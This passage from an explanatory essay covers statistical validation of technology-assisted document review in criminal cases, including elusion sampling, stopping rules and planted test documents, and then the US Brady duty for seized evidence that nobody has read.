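- documents missed ≈ size of the unread set × (relevant documents in the sample ÷ sample size)
- recall ≈ documents found ÷ (documents found + documents missed)

Suppose a lawyer reads a random 3,000 of the 900,000 unread documents in Dana's case and finds three relevant ones. The estimate is 900,000 × 3 ÷ 3,000, or 900 missed documents, which makes recall 9,000 ÷ 9,900, or 91%. The true figures are 1,000 and 90%, so the estimate is close, but it rests on only three documents. Another random 3,000 could easily have contained one relevant document or six, which would have made the recall estimate 97% or 83%.

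A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the estimate. The upper limit for elusion is the rate at which a sample of 3,000 would contain three or fewer relevant documents only 2.5% of the time. That rate is about 0.29%, or 2,630 missed documents. The lower limit is the rate at which the sample would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.021%, or 186 documents. The 95% interval for recall therefore runs from 9,000 ÷ 11,630 to 9,000 ÷ 9,186, or roughly 77% to 98%.

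Lawyers often ask for a sample with a 2% margin of error instead. The law firm Sidley reports a ruling that describes this margin as typical for an elusion test, with samples of 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, call the usual reading of that margin a fallacy, because the 2% is a share of the whole set being sampled. Two per cent of Dana's unread set is 18,000 documents, but only 1,000 documents in the set are relevant.

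It is better to choose a sample size based on the recall the team needs. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from a professional association for e-discovery specialists, lists the inputs: the number of relevant documents found, the number left unread, the lowest acceptable recall and the expected elusion rate. If Dana's team wants at least 80% recall, it can miss at most 2,250 documents, or 0.25% of the unread set. Finding no relevant documents in a sample of about 1,200 would establish that level of recall with 95% confidence. But the review missed 1,000 documents, so a sample that size would contain no relevant documents only 26% of the time. The team needs a larger sample, which could include a few relevant documents and still show at least 80% recall.

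A control set works differently. It is a random sample of the whole collection that people label before the review begins and keep out of the training data. During the review, the team counts how many of its relevant documents people have reached:

- recall ≈ relevant control documents found ÷ all relevant control documents

A control set of 3,000 documents in Dana's case would contain about 30 relevant ones. If the review found 27 of them, estimated recall would be 90%, with an interval of 73% to 98%. Narrowing that to 86% to 93% would take about 300 relevant documents, which means labelling 30,000. People also label a control set when they know least about the case, so they may mark evidence of Dana's alibi as irrelevant. Leaving that evidence unread then won't count as a miss.

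Sampling the whole collection after the review has ended avoids that problem, because the person labelling the sample knows what the team has learned. Redgrave's expert did this. The recall formula is the same as for a control set, but most of the labels go to irrelevant documents. In Dana's case, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten relevant documents. If the review had found nine of them, the interval for recall would run from about 55% to nearly 100%.

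Some teams use a shortcut called the countdown method. They estimate the total number of relevant documents from a sample and stop when they have found that many. If a sample of 3,000 from Dana's collection happened to contain 27 relevant documents, the estimated total would be 9,000, and the review would look complete with 1,000 relevant documents still missing. Finding one more would push estimated recall above 100%. If the sample contained 33, the estimate would be 11,000, and the team could read the whole collection without finding that many.

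### Why a sample misses rare documents

Each document in the unread set has a 3,000 ÷ 900,000 chance of being in the sample, so it has a 99.67% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 exculpatory documents are left out is 0.9967 to the power of 20, or about 93.5%. This leaves the 6.5% chance of finding at least one.

To raise the chance of finding at least one of the 20 exculpatory documents to 95%, the sample size n has to satisfy (1 − n ÷ 900,000)²⁰ = 0.05. The twentieth root of 0.05 is about 0.861, so n is 0.139 × 900,000, or about 125,000 documents. That is more than people read in the entire review. At one document a minute and 37 hours a week, one person would need more than a year to read the sample and might find only one of the 20.

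The fewer documents there are to find, the larger the sample has to be. If Dana's three messages were the only ones to find in the unread set, a 95% chance of catching at least one would require a sample of about 568,000 documents. For a single message, it would require 855,000, which is 95% of the unread set.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no sampling plan can do much better without some knowledge of where the missing documents are. Their proof covers any plan that rarely passes an unread set containing m or more relevant documents and usually passes one containing none, even if the plan chooses each document based on the labels so far. If an unread set of N documents contains nothing relevant, such a plan must read at least (1 − α − β) × N ÷ m documents on average, where α is the risk of wrongly passing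 a bad set and β is the risk of failing a clean one. With both risks at 5% and m set to 20, the minimum average in Dana's case is 40,500 documents.

The proof starts with a plan that passes an unread set containing no relevant documents. If m relevant documents were then hidden among those the plan never opened, the labels would be the same, so the plan would wrongly pass the set. The only way to make this error unlikely is to open many documents.

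Grossman and Cormack also conclude from practice that for a very small share of a population, "no reasonable estimate can be achieved by sampling". A random sample is a good test of ordinary recall, but in a case like Dana's a clean result provides almost no evidence about whether the triage missed exculpatory documents.

### Errors by the people who read

The elusion test also assumes that people correctly labelled everything they read. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers on discovery, uses an invented example to show how much this assumption can matter. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 not relevant, and the software leaves 4 million unread. An elusion sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%.

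Then someone samples the reviewers' decisions and finds that 10% of the documents they accepted are irrelevant and 40% of those they rejected are relevant. The wrong rejections add another 300,000 misses, so recall falls to 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest chose an extreme error rate, but real reviews have produced large gaps too. In the Redgrave study, the elusion sample for the older ranking tool contained nothing relevant, so the tool's estimated recall was 100%. The expert's figure for the same review, which also counted the relevant documents that contract reviewers had rejected, was 64%. Forrest also cites a 2024 study, co-written by Grossman and Cormack, in which one comparison gave a recall of 91% by the elusion method and 55% from a fuller sample.

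The person who labels the validation sample can add a further bias. If every document in it comes from the unread set, the labeler knows that the software has rejected them all and may not look very hard. Grossman and Cormack consider it well established that such knowledge influences reviewers, whatever their motives. They recommend a blind review, in which the sample mixes documents the review accepted with documents it rejected, in random order, and the labeler can't see earlier labels or scores.

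Blind readers make mistakes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the reader recognises at least 80% of the relevant documents in an elusion sample, dividing the upper limit on missed documents by 0.8 is enough to allow for those the reader overlooks. In Dana's case, the limit would rise from 2,630 to about 3,290, and the lowest plausible recall would fall from 77% to 73%. This correction works only if the reader's accuracy is known, and nobody knows how accurately readers recognise exculpatory documents. If they recognise only half of them, the sample of 125,000 has to double to 250,000.

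### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A US antitrust case about chicken producers supplied a widely copied way of dealing with reader error. The order on searching in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) was the work of Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master, an outside specialist who manages part of a case. For a party using TAR, validation goes like this:

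1. The party reviews documents until it reasonably believes it has found substantially all the relevant ones.
2. It divides the collection into documents that the review marked relevant, documents that a person read and rejected, and documents that TAR left unread.
3. It draws 500 documents at random from those marked relevant, 500 from those rejected by a person and 2,000 from those left unread.
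4. It mixes all 3,000 together. A lawyer who knows the case labels them without being told which group a document came from or how anyone labelled it before.
5. It scales up the results for each group and calculates recall.
6. It gives the other side a table of the lawyer's decisions, the recall estimate and copies of any relevant documents that the review had missed, except legally privileged ones.
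7. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected and unread documents still include a substantial number that are important and not duplicates, the review continues and the party repeats the validation as needed. The special master settles disagreements.

Applied to Dana's case, with some invented reader errors, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
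|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 9,000 | 500 | 450 | 8,100 |
| Read and rejected | 91,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,820 |
| Unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 900 |

In this example, readers missed 1,820 relevant documents, about twice the 900 that the software missed. Recall is therefore 8,100 ÷ (8,100 + 1,820 + 900), or 75%. An elusion test on the same unread documents would have given 91%.

Under the order, a blind estimate of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but is not a pass mark. It also matters whether the missed documents were new and important. That test suits a criminal case better than any percentage does, since a prosecutor should worry more about one missed alibi than about a thousand missed copies of an invoice. A party that has people read every document must also validate its review, drawing 2,500 of the 3,000 documents from those the readers rejected.

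Courts are still using the Broiler Chicken method. Forrest quotes an April 2025 ruling in litigation over insulin prices, in which a judge rejected a defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample and ordered this method instead.

For Dana, the protocol has serious gaps. Its sample of 2,000 unread documents would have about a 4% chance of containing any of the 20 exculpatory ones. It also calls for a single estimate of recall without a confidence interval, although finding two relevant documents in 2,000 could mean anywhere from about 110 to 3,250 missed documents. Finally, it assumes the collection is complete but defines it as what remains after any keyword search, so documents that the search terms missed are never sampled.

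Grossman and Cormack's 2020 version fixes the keyword problem by adding a separate sample of 1,600 documents that the search terms excluded. They also suggest having a second, equally qualified team label the validation sample. If the review's recall is as good as the second team's, the review has done about as well as people reading everything would. As of 2020, they knew of nobody who had tried such a comparison.

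Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari address the missing confidence interval by combining a low estimate of the relevant documents found with a high estimate of those missed, which gives a minimum recall at a stated level of confidence. In their example, software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. A sample of 500 selected sentences contains 100 relevant ones, and a sample of 300 excluded sentences contains none. The simple estimate of recall is 100%, but the minimum at 95% confidence is 85%. If the excluded sample had contained two relevant sentences, the minimum would have been about 75%.

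### Repeating the test until it passes

Suppose Dana's team decides to stop once a random sample of 1,000 unread documents contains nothing relevant. If 1,000 of the 900,000 unread documents are relevant, a sample will miss all of them 33% of the time. When a sample does contain something relevant, the team adds the sample to the training data, reads a little more and draws another. Unless the extra reading finds many of the remaining relevant documents, the chance that at least one of five samples contains nothing relevant is about 86%.

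Some software manuals, such as Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, tell users who need more training to copy the labels from the elusion test into the classifier, rescore the documents, run the test again and consider whether the new elusion rate is acceptable. Retraining on the missed documents is sensible, but it is a mistake to report the final test as if it had been the only one.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that repeated testing makes a review more likely to stop when the sample happens to overestimate recall. This also happens with a control set if the team checks it after every batch and stops the first time estimated recall reaches the target. In their simplest example, every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. With a control set of ten documents, the review stops when reviewers reach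 the fifth of these, and true recall at that point averages only about 45%.

A team can test recall more than once if it plans for it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say that once people have used labels to improve a search, the same labels can't be used to certify it, so each new test needs a fresh sample or a procedure fixed in advance. One such procedure is to divide the permitted risk among the tests. For example, five tests with a 1% risk each keep the total risk within 5%, and each needs a sample only about 54% larger than a single test with a 5% risk would.

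### Stopping rules that come with a guarantee

Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the stopping rule before the review starts. The team labels random documents until it has, say, 14 relevant ones. It then reviews the documents in any order and stops when people have come across all 14. The chance that all 14 lie within the first 80% of relevant documents in the reading order is 0.8 to the 14th power, or 4.4%. So the team can be 95% confident that it has reached at least 80% of the relevant documents.

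With larger samples, the paper's rule allows a few documents that nobody has reached. The first two columns below come from the paper. The others apply the rule to a collection like Dana's, where 1% of documents are relevant.

| Relevant documents in the sample | How many the review must reach before stopping | Documents to label for the sample | Average recall at the stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
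| 14 | 14 | about 1,400 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | about 3,000 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | about 5,000 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | about 15,800 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | about 45,700 | 83% |

Average recall falls as the sample grows because a bigger sample lets the team stop sooner with the same confidence. Lewis and colleagues count this as a benefit. In one of their simulated reviews, the most expensive run cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30, because people had to keep reading until they reached the last few documents. A company that has to hand over 80% of its relevant documents gains nothing by reaching 93%, but a prosecutor has less reason to treat the extra reading as waste because it might help the defendant.

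The guarantee holds only if the sample is random and its labels are correct. With a sample of 14, one document wrongly labelled relevant could keep people reading almost to the end. A document counts as "reached" once a person opens it, so the rule doesn't cover readers who open Dana's text and reject it. Running the rule on exculpatory documents alone is also unrealistic, because finding 14 of the 20 by random sampling would mean labelling about two-thirds of the collection.

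Many teams stop reviewing when several batches in a row contain nothing relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) classes such rules as heuristics and recommends sample-based rules where a party needs a statistical guarantee. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show why a run of irrelevant batches can't provide that guarantee. Two collections could be identical in everything the team has read, but in one of them every unread document is relevant. The team would see the same labels in both, so it couldn't tell which collection it had.

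Other rules fill that gap with an assumption. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, added a text classifier's predictions to a method that models how quickly relevant documents turn up and estimates how many remain. The combined method outperformed several alternatives on medical, legal and news collections. A model like this can save a lot of reading when relevant documents tail off smoothly, but Dana's text about the costume isn't part of any such trend.

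The 2026 work by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari adds a way to choose how far down a finished ranking to read. Suppose Dana's team decides in advance how many misses it will accept and sets three possible cut-offs, at the top 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 documents. It tests the 300,000 cut-off first. If that passes, it tests 200,000 and then 100,000, stopping at the first failure and keeping the last cut-off that passed. Reading fewer documents can only increase the number of misses, so the team goes wrong only if it passes the first cut-off that should have failed. The risk of that is 5%, however many cut-offs the team tests. The method assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody adjusts the ranking after seeing them.

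Two other papers from 2026 question whether recall should be the target at all. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* proposes stopping when there is enough evidence for the decision the review is meant to inform. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* similarly objects that existing rules count relevant documents and ignore what each one contains.

Stopping the review once the investigator's conclusion is stable would be dangerous here, although both have a point and a prosecutor does care more about content than about a percentage. In a medical review, dozens of studies may measure the effect of the same drug, and one more seldom changes the answer. An investigator with 9,000 documents about false invoices may also feel that the answer has settled, but a single text could overturn it. The rule would end the review soonest in the cases that look strongest,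 including those that look strong because nobody has found the alibi.

### Checks for rare documents

The lower bound on sampling applies when investigators have no idea where to look. They usually have some idea, and the checks below use it.

#### Searching for the defence case

Grossman and Cormack recommend extra keyword searches of the unread set, aimed at important documents that differ from those already found. They compare this with audit sampling in accounting and think it can be very effective when relevant documents are scarce and someone can anticipate what the difficult ones look like.

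If Dana says that she was somewhere else when the largest invoice was approved, an officer could read every message she sent within an hour of the approval, which might be a few dozen. These would include the text about the costume, even if nobody had thought to search for the word "costume". This would be a far better use of the officer's time than reading a few hundred documents at random.

A search like this can prove that the review missed something. If it finds nothing, that counts against only the defence it was designed to test, and only if the timestamps are right. It will not find the colleague's request for Dana's password unless someone has also thought to ask who else could use her account.

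#### Targeted samples

If nobody knows enough to write a search, a team can still sample more heavily where missed documents seem likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unread documents are messages from Dana's phone, and ten of the 20 exculpatory documents are among them. A random sample of 3,000 of those messages would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one exculpatory document. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole unread set would have at most a 6.5% chance.

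The team has to estimate the misses on the phone and in the rest of the unread set separately before adding them up, or the heavily sampled phone will distort the total. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the combined limit is still valid if the team does this. Sampling the phone more heavily weakens the check everywhere else. If all 20 documents were on the mail server, a sample of the phone would find none of them.

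#### A second search

A second search is most useful when it differs from the first. If the first was a CAL review that looked for evidence of guilt, the second could be an LLM review with instructions about the defence, or another CAL review with separate labels for exculpatory documents.

If the two searches are independent, their overlap gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first search finds eight exculpatory documents and the second finds six, with four in common. The second search found half of the first search's documents, which suggests that it finds about half of all exculpatory documents. Its six documents would then imply a total of about 12. Together the searches found ten, so about two remain unfound.

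The estimate's weakness is its assumption that the two searches miss documents independently. If neither search can recognise the text about the costume, the estimate leaves it out. Searches that tend to miss the same documents will also tend to find the same ones, which makes the estimated total too low. A large disagreement between the searches is therefore good evidence that documents are missing, while close agreement is much weaker evidence that none are.

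#### Planted documents

A team can also plant test documents. Someone outside the review writes a few messages of the kind that would help the defendant, adds them to a working copy of the collection and checks whether the review finds them. The team must keep the originals untouched and remove every invented message afterwards, so that no false evidence ends up in the case file.

If the review finds all ten planted messages, the team can be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of messages like those. That estimate doesn't extend to messages that are harder to recognize. If a prosecutor plants ten emails saying "Dana didn't approve the invoice", finding them is much easier than finding a text about a costume. Missing a planted message is more informative, because it shows at least one kind of helpful document that the review can miss.

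Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a more systematic version. Software takes a random sample of documents known to be relevant and produces variants of each, such as paraphrases, misspellings or scanning errors. The team then counts how often the search rejects a variant. If the team tests one randomly chosen variant of each of 300 documents and the search rejects none, the team can be 97.5% confident that the search would reject no more than about 1.2% of such variants. The result covers only the kinds of change that the team chose in advance. To run this test for *exculpatory* documents, Dana's team would need a random sample of them to start from, which it doesn't have.

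Planting test documents is particularly good at exposing faults that occur before the ranking stage, as long as the documents go in at the start. Planting one message ending in "bribe." and another inside an exported mailbox could have revealed the two faults that damaged the SFO's prosecutions. The Broiler Chicken order addresses the first fault more simply, by requiring the parties to make their best efforts to disclose how their search software works, including whether there are "characters that cannot be searched or are treated as spaces or ignored".

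#### Counting files from seizure to review

To find documents that never reached the review system, someone has to account for every item at each stage. The other checks can't find these documents unless the team plants something at an earlier stage. In Dana's case, the forensic unit might extract 1,250,000 files. If the software removes 180,000 exact duplicates and 62,000 system files and fails to open 8,000 others, the remaining million should match the number available for review. A mismatch means files have gone missing, and the team can work through the 8,000 that failed to open. The Broiler Chicken order requires parties to disclose failures that are still unresolved when the time for exchanging evidence ends, such as encrypted documents that nobody could open.

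Forrest suggests using AI to look for gaps that a file count would not reveal. It could flag weeks when a normally busy employee seems to have sent no email, people who appear in important conversations but whose mailboxes nobody collected, and phrases such as "see attached" where the attachment is missing. Some gaps will have innocent explanations, but an investigator can ask a specific question about each one.

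The count also has to include the items inside containers. In the SFO's London Mining case, a log that counted each container as one file would have been short by only about 40 files, however many items the containers held. If the software had wrongly recorded the containers as processed, the totals would have matched.

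## Must prosecutors find evidence that nobody has read?

US courts have not settled whether prosecutors break the *Brady* rule by failing to disclose a document that would help the defense if nobody on their side has read it. English law is clearer. Nobody has to read every item, but investigators must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. Neither country's law guarantees that somebody will read every document that would help the defense.

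### What a defendant has to prove

In *Strickler v. Greene* (1999), the US Supreme Court divided a Brady violation into three elements, and a defendant who wants a new trial has to prove all of them:

- The evidence was favourable, because it was exculpatory or damaged a witness's credibility.
- The state suppressed it, "either willfully or inadvertently".
- Prejudice resulted, which means that the evidence was material.

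Inadvertent suppression includes forgetting about evidence. Kim's *Buried in Plain Sight* describes a Brooklyn murder case in which the prosecutor watched a video from a building's lobby camera, decided it was irrelevant, put it in a box and forgot about it. She then told the jury it was common sense that they would have seen a lobby video if one had existed. In 2019 New York's highest court ordered a new trial for the defendant, Derrick Ulett.

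That prosecutor had seen the video. If software ranks Dana's text near the bottom and nobody opens it, nobody has forgotten or misjudged it, and it is unclear whether holding the text without reading it counts as suppression.

The costume text might also fail the first element. In *United States v. Gray* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished evidence that is exculpatory on its face from "latent" evidence, which must be processed or supplemented before it becomes exculpatory. Chen explains in *Big Data and Brady Disclosures* that under this approach prosecutors must disclose only the first kind, such as another suspect's confession. A text about a child's costume helps Dana only when someone compares its time with the time of the invoice approval, so a prosecutor could argue that Brady would not cover it even if an officer had read it. That argument seems weak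 because comparing two times takes very little work, and *Gray* concerned a database that a government contractor held.

### Does "known" include unread?

The closest U.S. Supreme Court authority is *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). A Louisiana jury convicted Kyles of a murder outside a supermarket, and he was sentenced to death. He said he had been collecting his children from school at the time, and that an informer known as Beanie had framed him.

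Before the trial, prosecutors told the defence that there was "no exculpatory evidence of any nature". But the police had six eyewitness statements, records of Beanie's changing story, and a list of the cars parked at the supermarket on the night of the murder. Kyles's car was not on the list, although prosecutors argued at his second trial that a photograph showed it at the supermarket.

Louisiana asked for a lenient rule, partly because the police had not given some of this evidence to the prosecutor until after the trial. The Court refused, holding that prosecutors have a duty to find out about favourable evidence "known to the others acting on the government's behalf", including the police.

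The difficulty for Dana is the word "known". In *Kyles*, police officers had collected and written down the evidence, so the Court did not need to consider a document that nobody had seen. Hartline and colleagues point out that later cases have not settled that question. Those cases concern information that somebody on the prosecution side knew about, or information in databases that outsiders held.

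Hartline and colleagues expect courts to extend the duty because they have extended it before. *Brady* covered evidence the defence had asked for. Later decisions dropped the need for a request, and *Kyles* extended the duty to evidence the police know about. This trend is only modest evidence of what a court will do next, especially since the Court has used the word "known" more than once.

A better argument draws on the U.S. Supreme Court's reason for making prosecutors responsible for weighing undisclosed evidence, which was that the prosecution "alone can know what is undisclosed". Nobody knows what is in Dana's unread text, but only the prosecution can find out.

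Lower courts give some support to both sides. According to Chen, most do not require prosecutors to discover information that they do not possess or are not aware of. This doesn't settle Dana's case, because the police possess her text without being aware of it. Chen also quotes a ruling that prosecutors have a duty to examine documents for *Brady* material, however long that takes. Some courts have required prosecutors to investigate when they have grounds for suspicion. In *Burnside*, a district court held that prosecutors violated *Brady* by failing to look into their suspicion that cooperating witnesses had attended meetings and court hearings while high on drugs.

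The Justice Department's manual already goes further, telling federal prosecutors that, in general, "all evidence and information gathered during the investigation should be reviewed", including anything from searches. But this is department policy, and a defendant who wants a new trial under *Brady* still has to show a constitutional violation.

### Weighing the burden against the likely yield

Before *Kyles*, some federal appeals courts had made the duty to search depend on the chance of finding something. The best-known example is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Xavier Brooks* (1992). A police officer testified that she had bought crack from Brooks and had seen him hide some bags. About six weeks after the trial, she was shot dead in another officer's apartment, apparently with her own service revolver. The court noted that the government had no case without her testimony. It had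 to decide whether prosecutors must search for exculpatory information as well as disclose what they have, and whether that duty extends to other agencies' files.

Hartline and colleagues report that the court used a balancing test: the more work a proposed search would take, the more likely it must be to produce something before a court will order it. *Kyles* ruled out such balancing when another member of the prosecution team already knows of the evidence, but a court could still use it for evidence that nobody knows about.

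Applied to Dana's case, the balance gives very different answers for different searches. Suppose all 20 exculpatory documents are among the 900,000 unread ones:

- Reading every unread document, at one a minute, would take one person more than eight and a half years. The reader would find one exculpatory document for every 750 hours of work, on average.
- Reading the few dozen messages that Dana sent within an hour of the invoice approval would take less than an hour and would turn up the alibi.

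A court using the *Brooks* approach could easily require the second search but not the first. Yet the second search makes sense only if somebody has suggested an alibi. The approach therefore helps defendants least when nobody, including the defendant, suspects that their best evidence exists. Dana, for example, may not remember that she sent a text from the play.

If a prosecutor can run an LLM over the unread documents with instructions to look for alibis and other suspects, searching them becomes less of a burden and the duty to do so should grow. But Hartline and colleagues note that TAR can make a whole review cheaper while making each further exculpatory document more expensive to find, because the software moves the obvious documents to the top and leaves an unread set that is mostly irrelevant. A court would have to decide whether to compare the cost of the extra search with what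 it would find or with the money the software has already saved.

### The bad-faith rule

The Supreme Court was far less demanding in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Police had failed to test blood and semen stains on a victim's clothing, or to preserve the clothing so that the defence could test it. The Court held that losing evidence that is only "potentially useful" does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith, which requires more than negligence.

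If courts treated an unread document as only potentially exculpatory, Dana would have to prove bad faith. She would almost certainly lose, because a reviewer who follows a ranked list and stops at a reasonable point has not acted in bad faith. Hartline and colleagues warn that this interpretation would give prosecutors little reason to set up their software to find evidence for the defence.

There is good reason to treat Dana's text differently from the evidence in *Youngblood*, which had deteriorated or was gone, so a court could only guess what a test would have shown. Dana's text still exists, and once somebody opens it, a judge can read it and decide whether it would have mattered. Failing to read a document is quite like failing to test evidence, but the Court's concern about guessing does not apply to a document that is still on the drive.

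If the police had wiped the drive before anyone looked, *Youngblood* would apply directly. Kim explains that a defendant can avoid the bad-faith requirement only by showing that the item's exculpatory value was apparent before the item disappeared and that no comparable evidence was reasonably available. Nobody could show that the exculpatory value of an unread text was apparent. Dana's lawyer should therefore ask the government early to preserve the data.

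### Would strict liability help?

Hartline and colleagues want courts to hold prosecutors strictly liable. The prosecution would violate *Brady* whenever its team possessed material evidence that helped the defendant and the defence did not receive it, even if nobody had reason to suspect that the evidence existed.

They argue that this would encourage prosecutors to configure their software well without requiring judges to prescribe search methods that soon go out of date. It would also stop prosecutors from benefiting by not looking. Even if a good search misses something, they think the prosecution should bear the consequences, because it was best placed to prevent the error and because mistakes that count against the prosecution don't convict innocent people.

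The proposal would also leave Dana with less to prove. Under a negligence rule, her lawyer would have to show that a reasonable search would have found the text, which would mean learning how reviewers labelled documents, what instructions they wrote and when they stopped. Under strict liability, her lawyer could prove the suppression element by showing only that the text was on the seized drive and that the defence never got it.

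#### How strong is the incentive?

The threat of losing a conviction works only if somebody later finds the document. Hartline and colleagues accept that when nobody does, the defence is harmed without knowing it.

Even a defendant who finds the document may lose on materiality. Garrett and Gershowitz (2026), in *The Brady Materiality Standard*, studied a database of 808 state and federal rulings from 2015 to 2019. Courts found a Brady violation in 81. In more than 100 others, they accepted that prosecutors had withheld favourable evidence but held that it was not material. Defendants therefore lost more than half the time when courts agreed that favourable evidence had been withheld.

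Suppose that in each of 100 convictions, one important document is in a set nobody read, and five of those documents later come to light. If courts found those five material at the rate in that study, about two of the 100 defendants would get new trials. The figure of five is invented, and the true number could be lower. On these assumptions, a prosecutor deciding whether to pay for an extra search would weigh a certain cost against roughly a 2% chance of losing the conviction.

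The chance also depends on the type of evidence. In 77% of the rulings that Garrett and Gershowitz classed as favourable but not material, the evidence could only have been used to discredit a witness. The finance director's email is evidence of this type, because it contradicts what he told the police. Courts can also find evidence pointing to another suspect immaterial. In *Turner v. United States* (2017), the government had withheld a lead to a different attacker, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the withheld material was too weak or too distant from the main issues.

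Garrett and Gershowitz also found that many courts focused on how guilty the defendant looked at trial, when they should have asked what the withheld evidence would have added. Nearly a tenth relied on that reasoning alone. This is particularly unfair to someone in Dana's position, because if reviewers searched only for evidence of guilt, the trial record will look strong partly because of the search she is complaining about.

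Unread documents also weaken a rule meant to help defendants. *Kyles* requires courts to consider all the suppressed evidence together, so three items that are weak separately may be material in combination. But a court can consider only the items that someone has found. If Dana's lawyer finds the finance director's email while the alibi and the password request remain unread, the judge will weigh the email alone.

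Guilty pleas, which account for most convictions, reduce the incentive further. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence before a guilty plea. Kim notes that the Court left open whether they must disclose exculpatory evidence at that stage, and that the federal appeals courts are split on the question.

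Strict liability might also discourage an office from rechecking its old unread evidence sets, because the results could be used to challenge its own convictions. Liability based on possession would give investigators a reason to keep less data, or to protect themselves by handing the defence the whole collection.

#### What if no search could have found it?

Prosecutors can fairly object that they can't read everything. Kim cites the district attorney's office in Jefferson County, Colorado, which says that a felony prosecutor with about 100 cases can be responsible for some 400 hours of video. Watching it all would take nearly 11 full-time weeks, but Colorado prosecutors have to disclose specified evidence within 21 days of a defendant's first appearance after charges. Under strict liability, a prosecutor who ran two careful searches could lose a conviction just as one who ran none could.

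How serious this is depends on the purpose of a new trial. A new trial meant as punishment would be unjust to a careful prosecutor. But *Brady* has applied "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution" since 1963, and the U.S. Supreme Court has described materiality as a test of whether the verdict is "worthy of confidence". If Dana's alibi makes her conviction unreliable, the conviction is just as unreliable however carefully the prosecutor searched.

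That is the better argument for strict liability. Strict liability would correct some bad verdicts, but it probably wouldn't do much to improve searches, because so few misses would lead to a new trial. It may also let a guilty person go free, because witnesses forget and the state can't always prove its case a second time.

### Rules about the search itself

A court could instead regulate the search before the trial. Chen argues that the discovery rules and the courts' inherent powers already allow federal district judges to order prosecutors to take reasonable steps to find and identify favourable evidence. Such an order doesn't depend on anyone finding the missed document years later. In Dana's case, a judge could require a separate search for signs that someone else had used her account. But the judge has to know which steps are reasonable, and Hartline and colleagues worry that detailed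 rulings about software will soon be obsolete.

The law professor Andrew Chin argues in *Rebuilding Brady for Machine-Mediated Discovery* (2026), as quoted by Hartline and colleagues, that review by software makes courts face a question they have mostly avoided, "what counts as a constitutionally adequate process for finding favorable evidence" in the state's own files. Chin also told them that the problem extends beyond TAR. If evidence of guilt tends to cluster and evidence of innocence doesn't, any search for material similar to what has already been found will favour the prosecution, even when an investigator does it by following one lead to the next.

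Andrew Ferguson, who has written about prosecutors' use of large databases since 2020, looks at an earlier stage. Police and prosecutors increasingly use linked systems that combine data from several agencies, and he warns that designers may build these systems to flag evidence of guilt but not evidence that helps a suspect. He proposes building in procedures for finding evidence that helps the suspect. In more recent work on real-time crime centres, where police monitor camera feeds and other data, he proposes extending *Brady* to the types of evidence that prosecutors routinely examine for their own purposes.

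That idea would suit Dana's case. If prosecutors routinely search employees' phones for messages about invoices, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also have to search them for an alibi. But Hartline and colleagues note that Ferguson focuses on evidence that someone on the prosecution side knows or once knew about, such as an event that an officer saw and a body camera recorded. He assumes that the duty to search applies in large data systems, though whether it covers a document no human has opened is still in doubt.

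### Data outside the warrant

The Constitution may sometimes prevent prosecutors from searching for the evidence. If officers copy a whole drive, the Fourth Amendment stops them from searching files outside their warrant unless they get a new one, even if some of those files contain Brady material.

*United States v. Ganias* (2016) arose from a warrant that US Army investigators obtained in November 2003 for data held by Taxes International, an accounting firm, one of whose clients they were investigating. They copied entire hard drives, including the records of many clients whom nobody suspected. By about December 2004 they had separated out the files that the warrant covered. Hartline and colleagues say the remaining files are in a legal limbo that courts have still not resolved. Some courts have made the problem harder by attaching conditions to warrants, such as limits on the dates that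 officers may search, a ban on involving the officers who know the case, or an order to return or destroy whatever falls outside the warrant.

Suppose the warrant in Dana's case covers emails about supplier payments, and officers copy the whole mail server. Her colleague's request to the IT desk for her password is probably outside the warrant. Hartline and colleagues set out three ways in which courts could deal with it:

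| Rule | What prosecutors would do with files outside the warrant | The password request |
|---|---|---|
| *Brady* does not apply to them | Ignore them, even if an analyst has noticed something helpful | Stays undisclosed |
| *Brady* applies to everything seized | Search them for evidence that helps the defence; a court might exclude any evidence of guilt they found | Disclosed if the search finds it |
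| The "encounter rule" | Disclose whatever they come across while sorting the files, but run no separate search | Disclosed only if an analyst happens to open it |

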